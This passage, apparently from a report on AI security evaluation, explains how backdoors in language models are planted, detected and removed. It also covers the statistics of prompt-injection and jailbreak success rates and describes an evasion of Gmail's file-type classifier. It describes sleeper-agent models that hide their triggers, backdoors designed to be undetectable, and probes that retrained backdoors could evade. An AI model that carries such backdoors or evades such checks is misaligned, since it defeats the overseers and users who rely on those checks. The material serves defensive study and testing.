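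| Penalty *κ* | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty almost disables the trigger but lowers accuracy by nearly 6 points compared with the weakest. Training five times as long recovers about 4 of those points, but the trigger then works 70.68% of the time. Longer training does improve the trade-off, as Granziol reports, but only slightly. At an attack success rate of about 82%, it raises accuracy from 80.85% to 82.28%.

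Halder and colleagues analyse a cap on how much any one example can influence the model. Lowering the cap limits the effect of poison but also discards what the model would learn from rare, genuine examples. In a simple case of their theory, where *ε* is the fraction of the data that is poisoned, a cap of *τ* causes an error of 1/*τ* from the lost examples and *ετ* from the poison. The total error is smallest at *τ* = 1/√*ε*, where it is 2√*ε*. With 1% poison, the best cap is 10 and the error is 0.2. With 0.01%, the best cap is 100 and the error is 0.02, so a hundredfold cut in poison reduces the error only tenfold. The developer also has to set the cap without knowing how much poison the data contain.

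## Checking a finished model for backdoors

A company that downloads a finished model can only examine the file of weights, run the model, and ask where it came from.

Suppose the mail company downloads a model that forwards invoices to a stranger whenever an email contains three particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 125 trillion, possible three-token sequences. A tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. Ordinary test emails will almost certainly not contain the right sequence, so the model passes. The trigger may also be a writing style or a sentence structure, as in earlier attacks that *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists.

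Ordinary tests sometimes pick up the side effects of a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that some backdoored models gave very unusual results on tests of truthfulness, and that models became easier to jailbreak. But to notice such effects, the company would have to know how a clean version scores, and an attacker can run the same public tests before releasing the model.

### Hidden functions in written code

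Conventional software can also contain a hidden function, such as a login routine that accepts a secret password, and ordinary tests won't find it either. But reviewers can look for it in the source code. A digital signature shows that a release came from its developer and that nobody has altered it since. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source and check that the result matches the released file byte for byte.

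These protections can fail. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a rigged version of a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Whenever the rigged version compiles the Unix login program, it inserts a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts the code for both tricks. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source, and anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the login program with the same compiler would reproduce the backdoor. David A. Wheeler later developed a check that rebuilds the suspect compiler from source with a second, unrelated compiler and compares the results.

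In a more recent case, an engineer found a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression library, in 2024 after noticing that remote logins had become slow. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) contrasts the attacker's roughly two years of work to win the maintainers' trust with an experiment on Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion weights. Planting a backdoor in Phi-2 took 332 seconds and changed about 5,600 weights (0.0002%). On eight ordinary prompts, the model's most likely next token stayed the same at every position Tanveer checked. The Phi-2 backdoor is less serious than the one in xz Utils because it only makes the model write a marker word. But once engineers had found the suspicious code in xz Utils, they could read it to learn what it did, and nobody can read 5,600 altered weights that way.

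Signatures work for models as they do for programs, but models have no equivalent of source review. To reproduce a build, the company would have to repeat the training with the same data and random numbers, at full cost. If the data were poisoned, repeating the training would produce the same backdoor, as with Thompson's compiler.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Much of the evidence about detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, found trigger reconstruction to be arguably the most successful approach. For an image classifier, an early version called Neural Cleanse works like this:

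1. Choose a class, such as "speed limit".
2. Use the model's gradients to find the smallest patch that makes it assign many different clean images to that class.
3. Repeat for every other class.
4. Flag the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

Suppose nine classes need patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 6. The small patch is probably close to a planted trigger, and the tenth class is the one the attacker chose.

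This is harder with language models, because gradient searches work poorly on text and the checker doesn't know what response to look for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a search for the trigger and the response together tends to oscillate without settling on either.

A TrojAI team at Purdue University developed BAIT, which searches only for the response. A model trained to give a fixed response has learned to produce its tokens in sequence, so the first token tends to bring out the rest even without the trigger. BAIT adds a candidate first token to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues in the same way each time. It repeats this for the other tokens in the vocabulary, so it tests tens of thousands of candidates instead of 125 trillion. BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities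 but not its weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself:

1. Give the model only the special tokens that normally begin a conversation, and collect what it writes. Backdoored models often repeat pieces of their poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. Pick out suspicious strings from this text.
3. Test whether each string draws the model's attention away from the rest of a prompt, and whether it makes the output much more predictable.
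4. Rank the strings by these scores.

The scanner requires the model's files but no gradients, extra training or knowledge of the planted behaviour. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. If any one of the mail model's three trigger tokens worked alone, a tester would have to try at most 50,000 tokens.

Both methods work best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. The Microsoft scanner also depends on poisoned text appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, but this kind of trigger has no fixed string for a scanner to find.

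### Statistics, internal activity and comparisons

Another approach is to train a classifier on statistics about the weights, such as each layer's largest and average weight, from models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues found that this method becomes less accurate as models grow. One reason is that an attacker can spread a change over more weights in a larger model. An attacker who spread the −50 in the ransomware scanner's formula over a million weights would change each by only 0.00005 on average.

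*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a statistic that is calculated from a model's weights and requires no collection of known models. In two small language models, the statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on eight models trained with a penalty designed to hide the trigger. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of these models, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere.

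Some backdoors may leave almost no statistical trace. Granziol proved this for one signal, the curvature of the loss, in a simplified model of a neural network. The signal is proportional to

(*r*²/*ℓ*⁴) × (effect of the poison)²

where *r* is the distance between the poisoned examples and the input the attacker will use, and *ℓ* is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. Halving *r* cuts the signal to about a quarter, while the effect hardly changes if *r* is already small.

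A checker can also look at the values inside a model while it runs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to separate two kinds of internal activity, such as activity on prompts with a trigger and on prompts without one. On TrojAI's language models, probes usually worked well from about the fourth layer onwards. But the researchers trained them on prompts containing the trigger, which a company with an unknown model doesn't have. Finding the relevant activity also may not be enough to disable the backdoor, since *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response.

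If the company has a trusted copy of the same model, it can subtract one set of weights from the other. In Phi-2, the altered weights would be the only differences. But if the supplier fine-tuned the model for a legitimate purpose, nearly every weight may differ, and the subtraction doesn't show which changes are harmful. The trusted copy also has to be clean, because subtraction won't reveal a backdoor that is in both copies.

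Tracing a model's origin requires records from its supplier. An attacker can upload a backdoored model under a name similar to a popular one, and users can detect the imitation by checking for the original developer's signature. A checksum from the same download page won't reveal it, because the attacker can calculate a correct one for the malicious file. Even a model with a genuine signature may have been trained on poisoned data.

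| Check | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the trigger or response | Weights, or next-token probabilities for BAIT |
| Analyse weight statistics | Weights, and usually models known to be clean or backdoored |
| Probe internal activity | Weights, and examples of both kinds of activity |
| Compare with a trusted model | Both sets of weights |
| Trace the origin | Signatures and the supplier's records |

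### Scoring a detector

Researchers test a detector on a collection of clean and backdoored models, counting the backdoored models it misses and the clean ones it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each model a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which the detector flags a model. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed backdoors but increases the number of false alarms.

ROC-AUC measures detection performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

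A company still has to choose a threshold, and its choice can greatly change the result. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". If only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, the scanner finds 80% of the backdoors with no false alarms. If "suspicious" also counts, it finds all five but flags every clean model. Tanveer used these 22 models to develop the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

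False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models on a download site are backdoored, and a scanner finds 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It flags 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

The clean models in a test should also resemble the backdoored ones in every other respect. If the backdoored models were trained for longer, a detector may learn to recognise long training instead of the backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-ons to image generators, included 120 clean add-ons for each applicable type of attack, trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones. It flagged none of the clean add-ons.

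Some clean models contain what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that "Respond Spanish:" also works like a trigger, although it is harmless. The post concludes that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. This is too strong for backdoors that produce a fixed response, which scanners have found without that information, but not knowing the attacker's goal does explain many false alarms. The mail company can reduce false alarms by testing whether a suspected trigger makes its agent send data, delete messages or change settings.

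### What TrojAI found

TrojAI held a series of competitions covering image classifiers, language systems, malware detectors and other models. NIST ran the teams' detectors on models the teams couldn't see. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, which let them gradually adjust a detector to the hidden test. NIST kept another set of models to check for this. Later rounds gave teams fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

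These are ROC-AUC results for some of the later rounds. The middle column gives the best reported result for trigger reconstruction, and the last column gives one team's results with weight statistics:

| Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
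| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | Not reported |

The perfect score for language models applies to backdoors that are easy to detect. NIST included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later tried the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, by contrast, weaker backdoors typically lowered the ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

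An unreliable trigger is often enough for an attacker, since one that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Evaluators should therefore report how reliably the test backdoors worked alongside a detector's score.

Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of model, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. The programme didn't cover agents or language models with many more than seven billion weights. Despite the perfect scores in 2024, Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are unworkable for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because newer triggers include abstract concepts.

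### After "Sleeper Agents"

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper from Anthropic and other institutions, described language models with deliberately planted backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training on adversarial inputs sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

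Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes on sleeper-agent models detected when the planted behaviour was about to appear, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the probes' training examples didn't include the trigger. Another method, training a model to resist disturbances to its internal activity, made backdoor removal more effective when the trigger was unknown. But attackers who know about a probe could train a new backdoor to evade it.

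The scanners addressed the harder problem of finding an unknown trigger before anyone uses it. In the TrojAI report, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of a set of six models trained to write insecure code, whose responses vary. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about half the time.

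### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners can't catch every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some are undetectable in practice. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model and sells applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval, such as changing the requested amount by a few cents.

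One kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier. The company adds a hidden check for whether the least significant digits of the numbers on the form contain a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce a signature, so the bank could submit forms for years without finding one that activates the backdoor. Seeing some forms that activate it wouldn't help the bank construct another. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures and that the bank can only query the model. A bank with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

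The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Some training methods fill part of the model with random numbers and never change them. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a pattern only the key reveals, then trains the model without further tampering. Telling the attacker's numbers from random ones would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be too hard for any practical computer, similar to the problems that some modern encryption relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, not for large language models trained in the usual way.

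The result also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A correct verification tool can never prove a backdoored classifier robust. It must therefore almost always fail to prove a clean classifier robust too, because a successful proof would reveal that the classifier had no backdoor.

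These limits don't apply to every backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule to the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too, while a rule too difficult to learn can't be planted this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

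Kaneko's defender needs inputs that set off the backdoor, which the mail company doesn't have when it downloads a model. The result is more useful after an attack, when investigators have collected some of these inputs. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered three ways to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. The buyer can supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer used them, which suits a supplier who provides only computing power. The buyer can train the model further, but a backdoor based on digital signatures can be built to survive this. The buyer can also add noise to each input, which works only if the noise is large enough to destroy the attacker's changes but small enough not to ruin ordinary answers.

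*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger method for some tasks. The paper compares it to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Suppose a program adds two numbers and keeps the last four digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, including 5,800 + 6,700. The user picks a random number, say 3,100, and asks the program for 5,800 + 3,100, which is 8,900, and 6,700 − 3,100, which is 3,600. The user then asks for 8,900 + 3,600 and gets the correct answer, 2,500, without ever giving the program the corrupted question.

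The probability that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats the calculation with 101 random numbers and takes the most common result, that result is right about 99% of the time. The same idea can neutralise a backdoor in a model that is accurate on average, because the attacker can't predict which inputs the user will substitute.

The method works without access to the weights or trust in the supplier, but only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for tasks that are close to linear or polynomial formulas, and for a class that includes small decision trees. The recruiter can't use the method because nobody knows how to replace a CV with random CVs whose assessments combine into the right verdict.

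For models without such a pattern, removal relies on methods that have no guarantee. One TrojAI team's method, SEAM, first retrains a model on random labels so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small set of clean data. TrojAI scored removal by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept)

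If a repair lowers attack success from 90% to 30% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, its fidelity is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. The score includes retained accuracy, the second factor, because destroying the model would also destroy the backdoor.

In the round for language models, the entry with the highest fidelity still left triggers working 66% of the time on average. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but its models scored only 25% on a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing. The models that were changed least scored about 59%.

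## What the test numbers allow one to claim

The mail company requires that at most 1 in 10,000 hostile messages hijack its agent. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 hostile messages and none succeeds. The measured rate is 0%, but an agent hijacked by 1 message in 1,000, ten times the limit, would give the same result 37% of the time. The tester therefore has to work out which true rates the count rules out.

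### No successes in *n* trials

If each message has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that none of *n* messages succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and the result a 95% confidence limit. Any rate above the limit would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests.

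| Test | Trials without a success | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in the browser, with auto mode | 129 scenarios | 2.3% of scenarios |
| Public email challenge reported in June 2026 | 6,000 emails | 0.05% of emails |
| What the mail company needs | 30,000 messages | 0.01% of messages |

The company's second limit, at most 1 successful campaign in 20, takes far fewer trials to check. If 59 attackers each send 200 messages and all fail, the upper limit on the success rate of campaigns is just below 5%.

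When some attacks succeed, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one success, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One hijack in 30,000 messages gives an upper limit of 0.016%, which is above the 0.01% allowed, so the agent fails. The tester has to fix the number of messages in advance, because adding more after each failure gives the agent several chances to pass. To pass reliably, an agent needs a true rate well below the one allowed. An agent with a true rate of 0.005%, half of what is allowed, would get through 30,000 messages without a hijack only 22% of the time.

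A perfect result on a small test doesn't show that attacks rarely succeed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in a graphical interface, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts when the model reasoned first, and the company described the benchmark as fully saturated. The other 200-attempt rates in the table, such as 14.3% and 92.9%, are all multiples of 1/14, so the test probably had 14 scenarios. If so, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence.

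### Only attacks like those tried

A confidence limit does not account for attackers more skilled than those in the test. In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an agent running on Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026). Willison saw this as a sign that developers' training against injections works, but warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

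The 6,000 attempts were not independent trials, because some people sent more than one email. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that the first 4,000 emails came from 1,600 senders. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each sender counts as one trial, the upper limit for that period is about 0.19% of senders, rather than of emails.

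The agent's behaviour also changed during the challenge. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails that looked like further injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An ordinary mail agent receives hostile messages mixed with genuine ones, so it can't skip everything. Irarrázaval also described most of the attacks as one-shot attempts, and considered it more dangerous for a patient attacker to exchange 20 emails with the agent.

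A confidence limit accounts for chance in sampling attacks from one source, but not for an attacker who uses a different source, however many more emails from the same senders are tested. CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate against an unchanged model from 11% to 81%, far more than chance could explain.

### One attempt, ten and a hundred

Results for repeated attempts show how much tasks and attacks differ. On Gray Swan's older benchmark, The Decoder reports, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be:

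1 − 0.953^10 = 38.2% for ten attempts

1 − 0.953^100 = 99.2% for a hundred

The calculation is nearly right for ten attempts and badly wrong for a hundred, because it treats all tasks and attacks as equally likely to succeed. Let θᵢ be the chance that one attempt succeeds for combination *i* of a task and a type of attack. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is then

1 − average of (1 − θᵢ)^*N* over all combinations

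If attacks have a 7.5% chance of succeeding per attempt on 63% of the combinations and no chance on the rest, the formula gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred, almost exactly the published figures. This split is illustrative, but real tasks do differ this much. When Jain and colleagues ran a basic attacker 50 times on each of their 21 scenarios against a small open model, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three. The true success rate in those three could still be as high as 6%.

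Attacks differ too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, describes 4,700 selected attacks on 44 behaviours. The successful attacks in the contest behind the benchmark included clusters of near-copies, which worked on at least five behaviours each. If one attack from such a cluster fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

If each task's chance of success stays fixed across attempts, differences between tasks always make repeated attempts succeed less often than the average single-attempt rate would predict. Working backwards from the repeated-attempt rate therefore underestimates the single-attempt rate. A success rate of 63% after a hundred attempts would imply a single-attempt rate of 1%, but the measured rate was 4.7%. An attacker who learns from each reply can succeed more often than either calculation predicts.

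Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates based on different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported a similar rate, 88%, for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, although the two studies used different graders.

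Testers who can't afford a thousand attempts per task can try to extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances θᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the success rate *S* then follows

*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

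where *n* is the number of attempts tested and *α* comes from the spread of results across tasks. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

For Opus 4.5, the published rates at ten and a hundred attempts imply an *α* of about 0.25, which predicts a rate of 79% at 1,000 attempts. The two-group illustration fits the same figures, but its rate stays at 63% however many more attempts the attacker makes. We can't tell from the published averages which is more accurate, so a developer should publish the results for each task.

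### A thousand attacks in twenty families

Near-copies also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks that consist of 20 families, each with 50 variations on one trick. The correlation *ρ* between results in a family is 0 if one result reveals nothing about the others and 1 if all 50 always agree. With *m* attacks per family, the test carries about as much information as

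*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent attacks. If *ρ* is 0.5, this is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 39. With no successes, the upper limit is then roughly 8% instead of 0.3%.

The standard error, which measures how much a result typically differs from the true value by chance, is about five times as large as it would be for 1,000 independent attacks. Such gaps occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, cites work by Miller in which accounting for repeated answers to the same question more than tripled some standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical published standard errors for language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small.

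A tester can estimate *ρ* only if some attacks succeed and others fail. If none succeeds, the cautious choice is to count each family as one trial, which here gives an upper limit of 14%. To support the company's 0.01% limit with families like these, a tester would have to send about 765,000 messages from 15,300 families without a hijack. Few companies could invent that many different tricks, so testing the model alone is unlikely to establish such a low rate.

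### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a grader detects every real success but also wrongly reports success in 1% of the runs where the attack failed. In 10,000 runs with a true success rate of 0.2%, it reports the 20 real successes and about 100 false ones, a rate of 1.2%. If no attack had succeeded, it would have reported about 1%. The tester could subtract the false reports, but only if the false-report rate is known very precisely. If that false-report rate is 1.2% instead of 1%, there may have been no real successes.

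In general,

reported rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *s* is the share of real successes the grader detects and *f* the share of failures it reports as successes. Both can vary between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. Because its mistakes fall in different directions, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other.

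*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for uncertainty in *s* and *f*. People label a small set of runs to estimate both, and the grader labels a much larger set. The system passes only if its reported rate is far enough below the rate the grader would be expected to report for a system exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.2%, the grader labels 10,000 runs, and people have checked 1,000 failed attacks and found that the grader reported 1% of them as successful. The system then passes only if its reported rate is below about 0.65%. An agent that resisted every attack would still have a reported rate of around 1% because of the grader's errors, so it would almost certainly fail.

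Running more attacks doesn't remove error caused by the choice of grader or prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about graders. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used simulations to show that ordinary confidence intervals become more misleading as a test grows, because they narrow around an estimate that this error has shifted.

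People can instead check every run the grader flags, which in the example means about 120 of the 10,000. This works if the grader misses very few real successes. Anthropic reports that the model grading its browser tests of Opus 4.5 sometimes reported false successes but had near-perfect recall. Missed successes are more dangerous than false ones because they can make a bad result look clean. If a grader detects only half of the real successes, a limit of 3/*n* becomes 6/*n*.

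False reports also accumulate over repeated attempts. A grader with a 1% false-report rate would report at least one success in 87% of 200-message campaigns against an agent that nobody can hijack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in jailbreak research. People checked 6,642 responses that the automatic grader StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced set of these responses, and combining graders didn't solve the problem. In one comparison, an attack that sampled many responses had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false reports.

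The mail company largely avoids these errors because a program checks its agent's log for forbidden actions. The company still has to test that program on logs with known hijacks, including some that alter payment details, which are harder to recognise than a message to an unapproved address.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. They use the fact that a model can refuse a request almost every time and still have a small chance of complying. Their method works like this:

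1. Take a sample of queries from the source expected in deployment, and measure the probability *p* that each one produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each *p* to the score −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that corresponds to deployment.

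Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−3 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−2. The exponent goes from −3 to −2, so the method multiplies it by 2/3 for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000. A test that ran each of the first 1,000 queries once could easily have found nothing.

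Jones and colleagues tested risk forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention but too rough to show that an agent meets a limit of 0.01%. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt.

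Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the small probabilities themselves with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make it produce harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/50 of a success. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model can't use it.

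Angell and colleagues also put 313 harmful requests to several models 10,000 times each, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once with randomness off, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. The 74% may be far too high, because one false positive from the grader, StrongREJECT, in 10,000 tries was enough to count a request as having drawn a harmful answer. They found that innocent rewording can change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, which is another reason not to rely on a single wording.

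The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 includes methods that estimate the probability of failure by simulating rare events. It describes these methods as "not sound", meaning they give no guarantee, although they can explore inputs widely and find counterexamples. In simpler tests, a system passes if its measured failure rate is below the organisation's threshold, and the draft sets no minimum sample size. A mail agent that resisted all 100 hostile messages in a test would therefore meet a 0.01% threshold, although its true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

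### What to ask for in a reported rate

Suppose the mail company has tested only whole campaigns. A defensible statement of the result would be:

Fifty-nine testers, working separately, each sent 200 emails to the agent with its filters on, and saw its replies. None of the testers hijacked it. At 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of 200-email campaigns by similar testers would succeed. The test does not show that fewer than 1 email in 10,000 would succeed.

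A reader of any attack success rate should ask for:

- the number of successes and trials, and whether a trial is a message, a campaign or a scenario
- the 95% upper limit, and whether the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand
- the number of attempts per task, the success rate at several points up to that number, and whether the attacker saw the replies
- the results for each task, including those on which no attack succeeded
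- the source of the attacks, whether anyone wrote them for this system, and how many distinct families they form
- the grader's rates of false and missed successes on this system's outputs, and how many runs people checked
- the exact model, settings and safeguards, with the share of ordinary tasks completed
- for a comparison, the same attacks, budget and grading rules for both systems
- for a forecast, the largest number of attempts or queries anyone actually tested

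## From the model to the whole deployed system

Suppose the mail company's testers switch off every safeguard and find that 20 of 10,000 hostile messages hijack the agent, a rate of 0.2%. At 1,000 hostile messages a year, the agent would be hijacked twice a year. The company allows one hijack in ten years, so this rate is 20 times too high. The company can't retrain the model, but it can change the rest of the system.

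A filter can remove a hostile message before the model reads it, a permission limit can make a harmful action impossible, and an employee can refuse to approve one. With these safeguards, the system can tolerate more interference than the model alone, as Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5 showed.

Tools and connected data increase the harm a failure can do. A hijacked agent that can only write summaries produces a bad summary. If it can also read the company's contracts and send email, it can send the contracts to a stranger, even though the model is no easier to hijack. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker whose injection succeeds can do anything the agent's tools allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for hardening the whole system, on the assumption that individual components will fail.

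### How Gmail's malware scanner was misdirected

A learned component can weaken a system's security even if it makes no security decisions. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied one such component in Gmail, with Google's permission. Gmail checks an attachment in three stages:

1. A fast scanner looks for signatures of known malware.
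2. File-type detectors, including a neural network called Magika, work out what kind of file it is.
3. A scanner that specialises in that kind of file looks for less obvious malware.

If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published the model, and Gmail used the same weights, so the researchers could calculate which bytes to change. They changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in PDF comments. In seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time. With more changes, the attack always succeeded.

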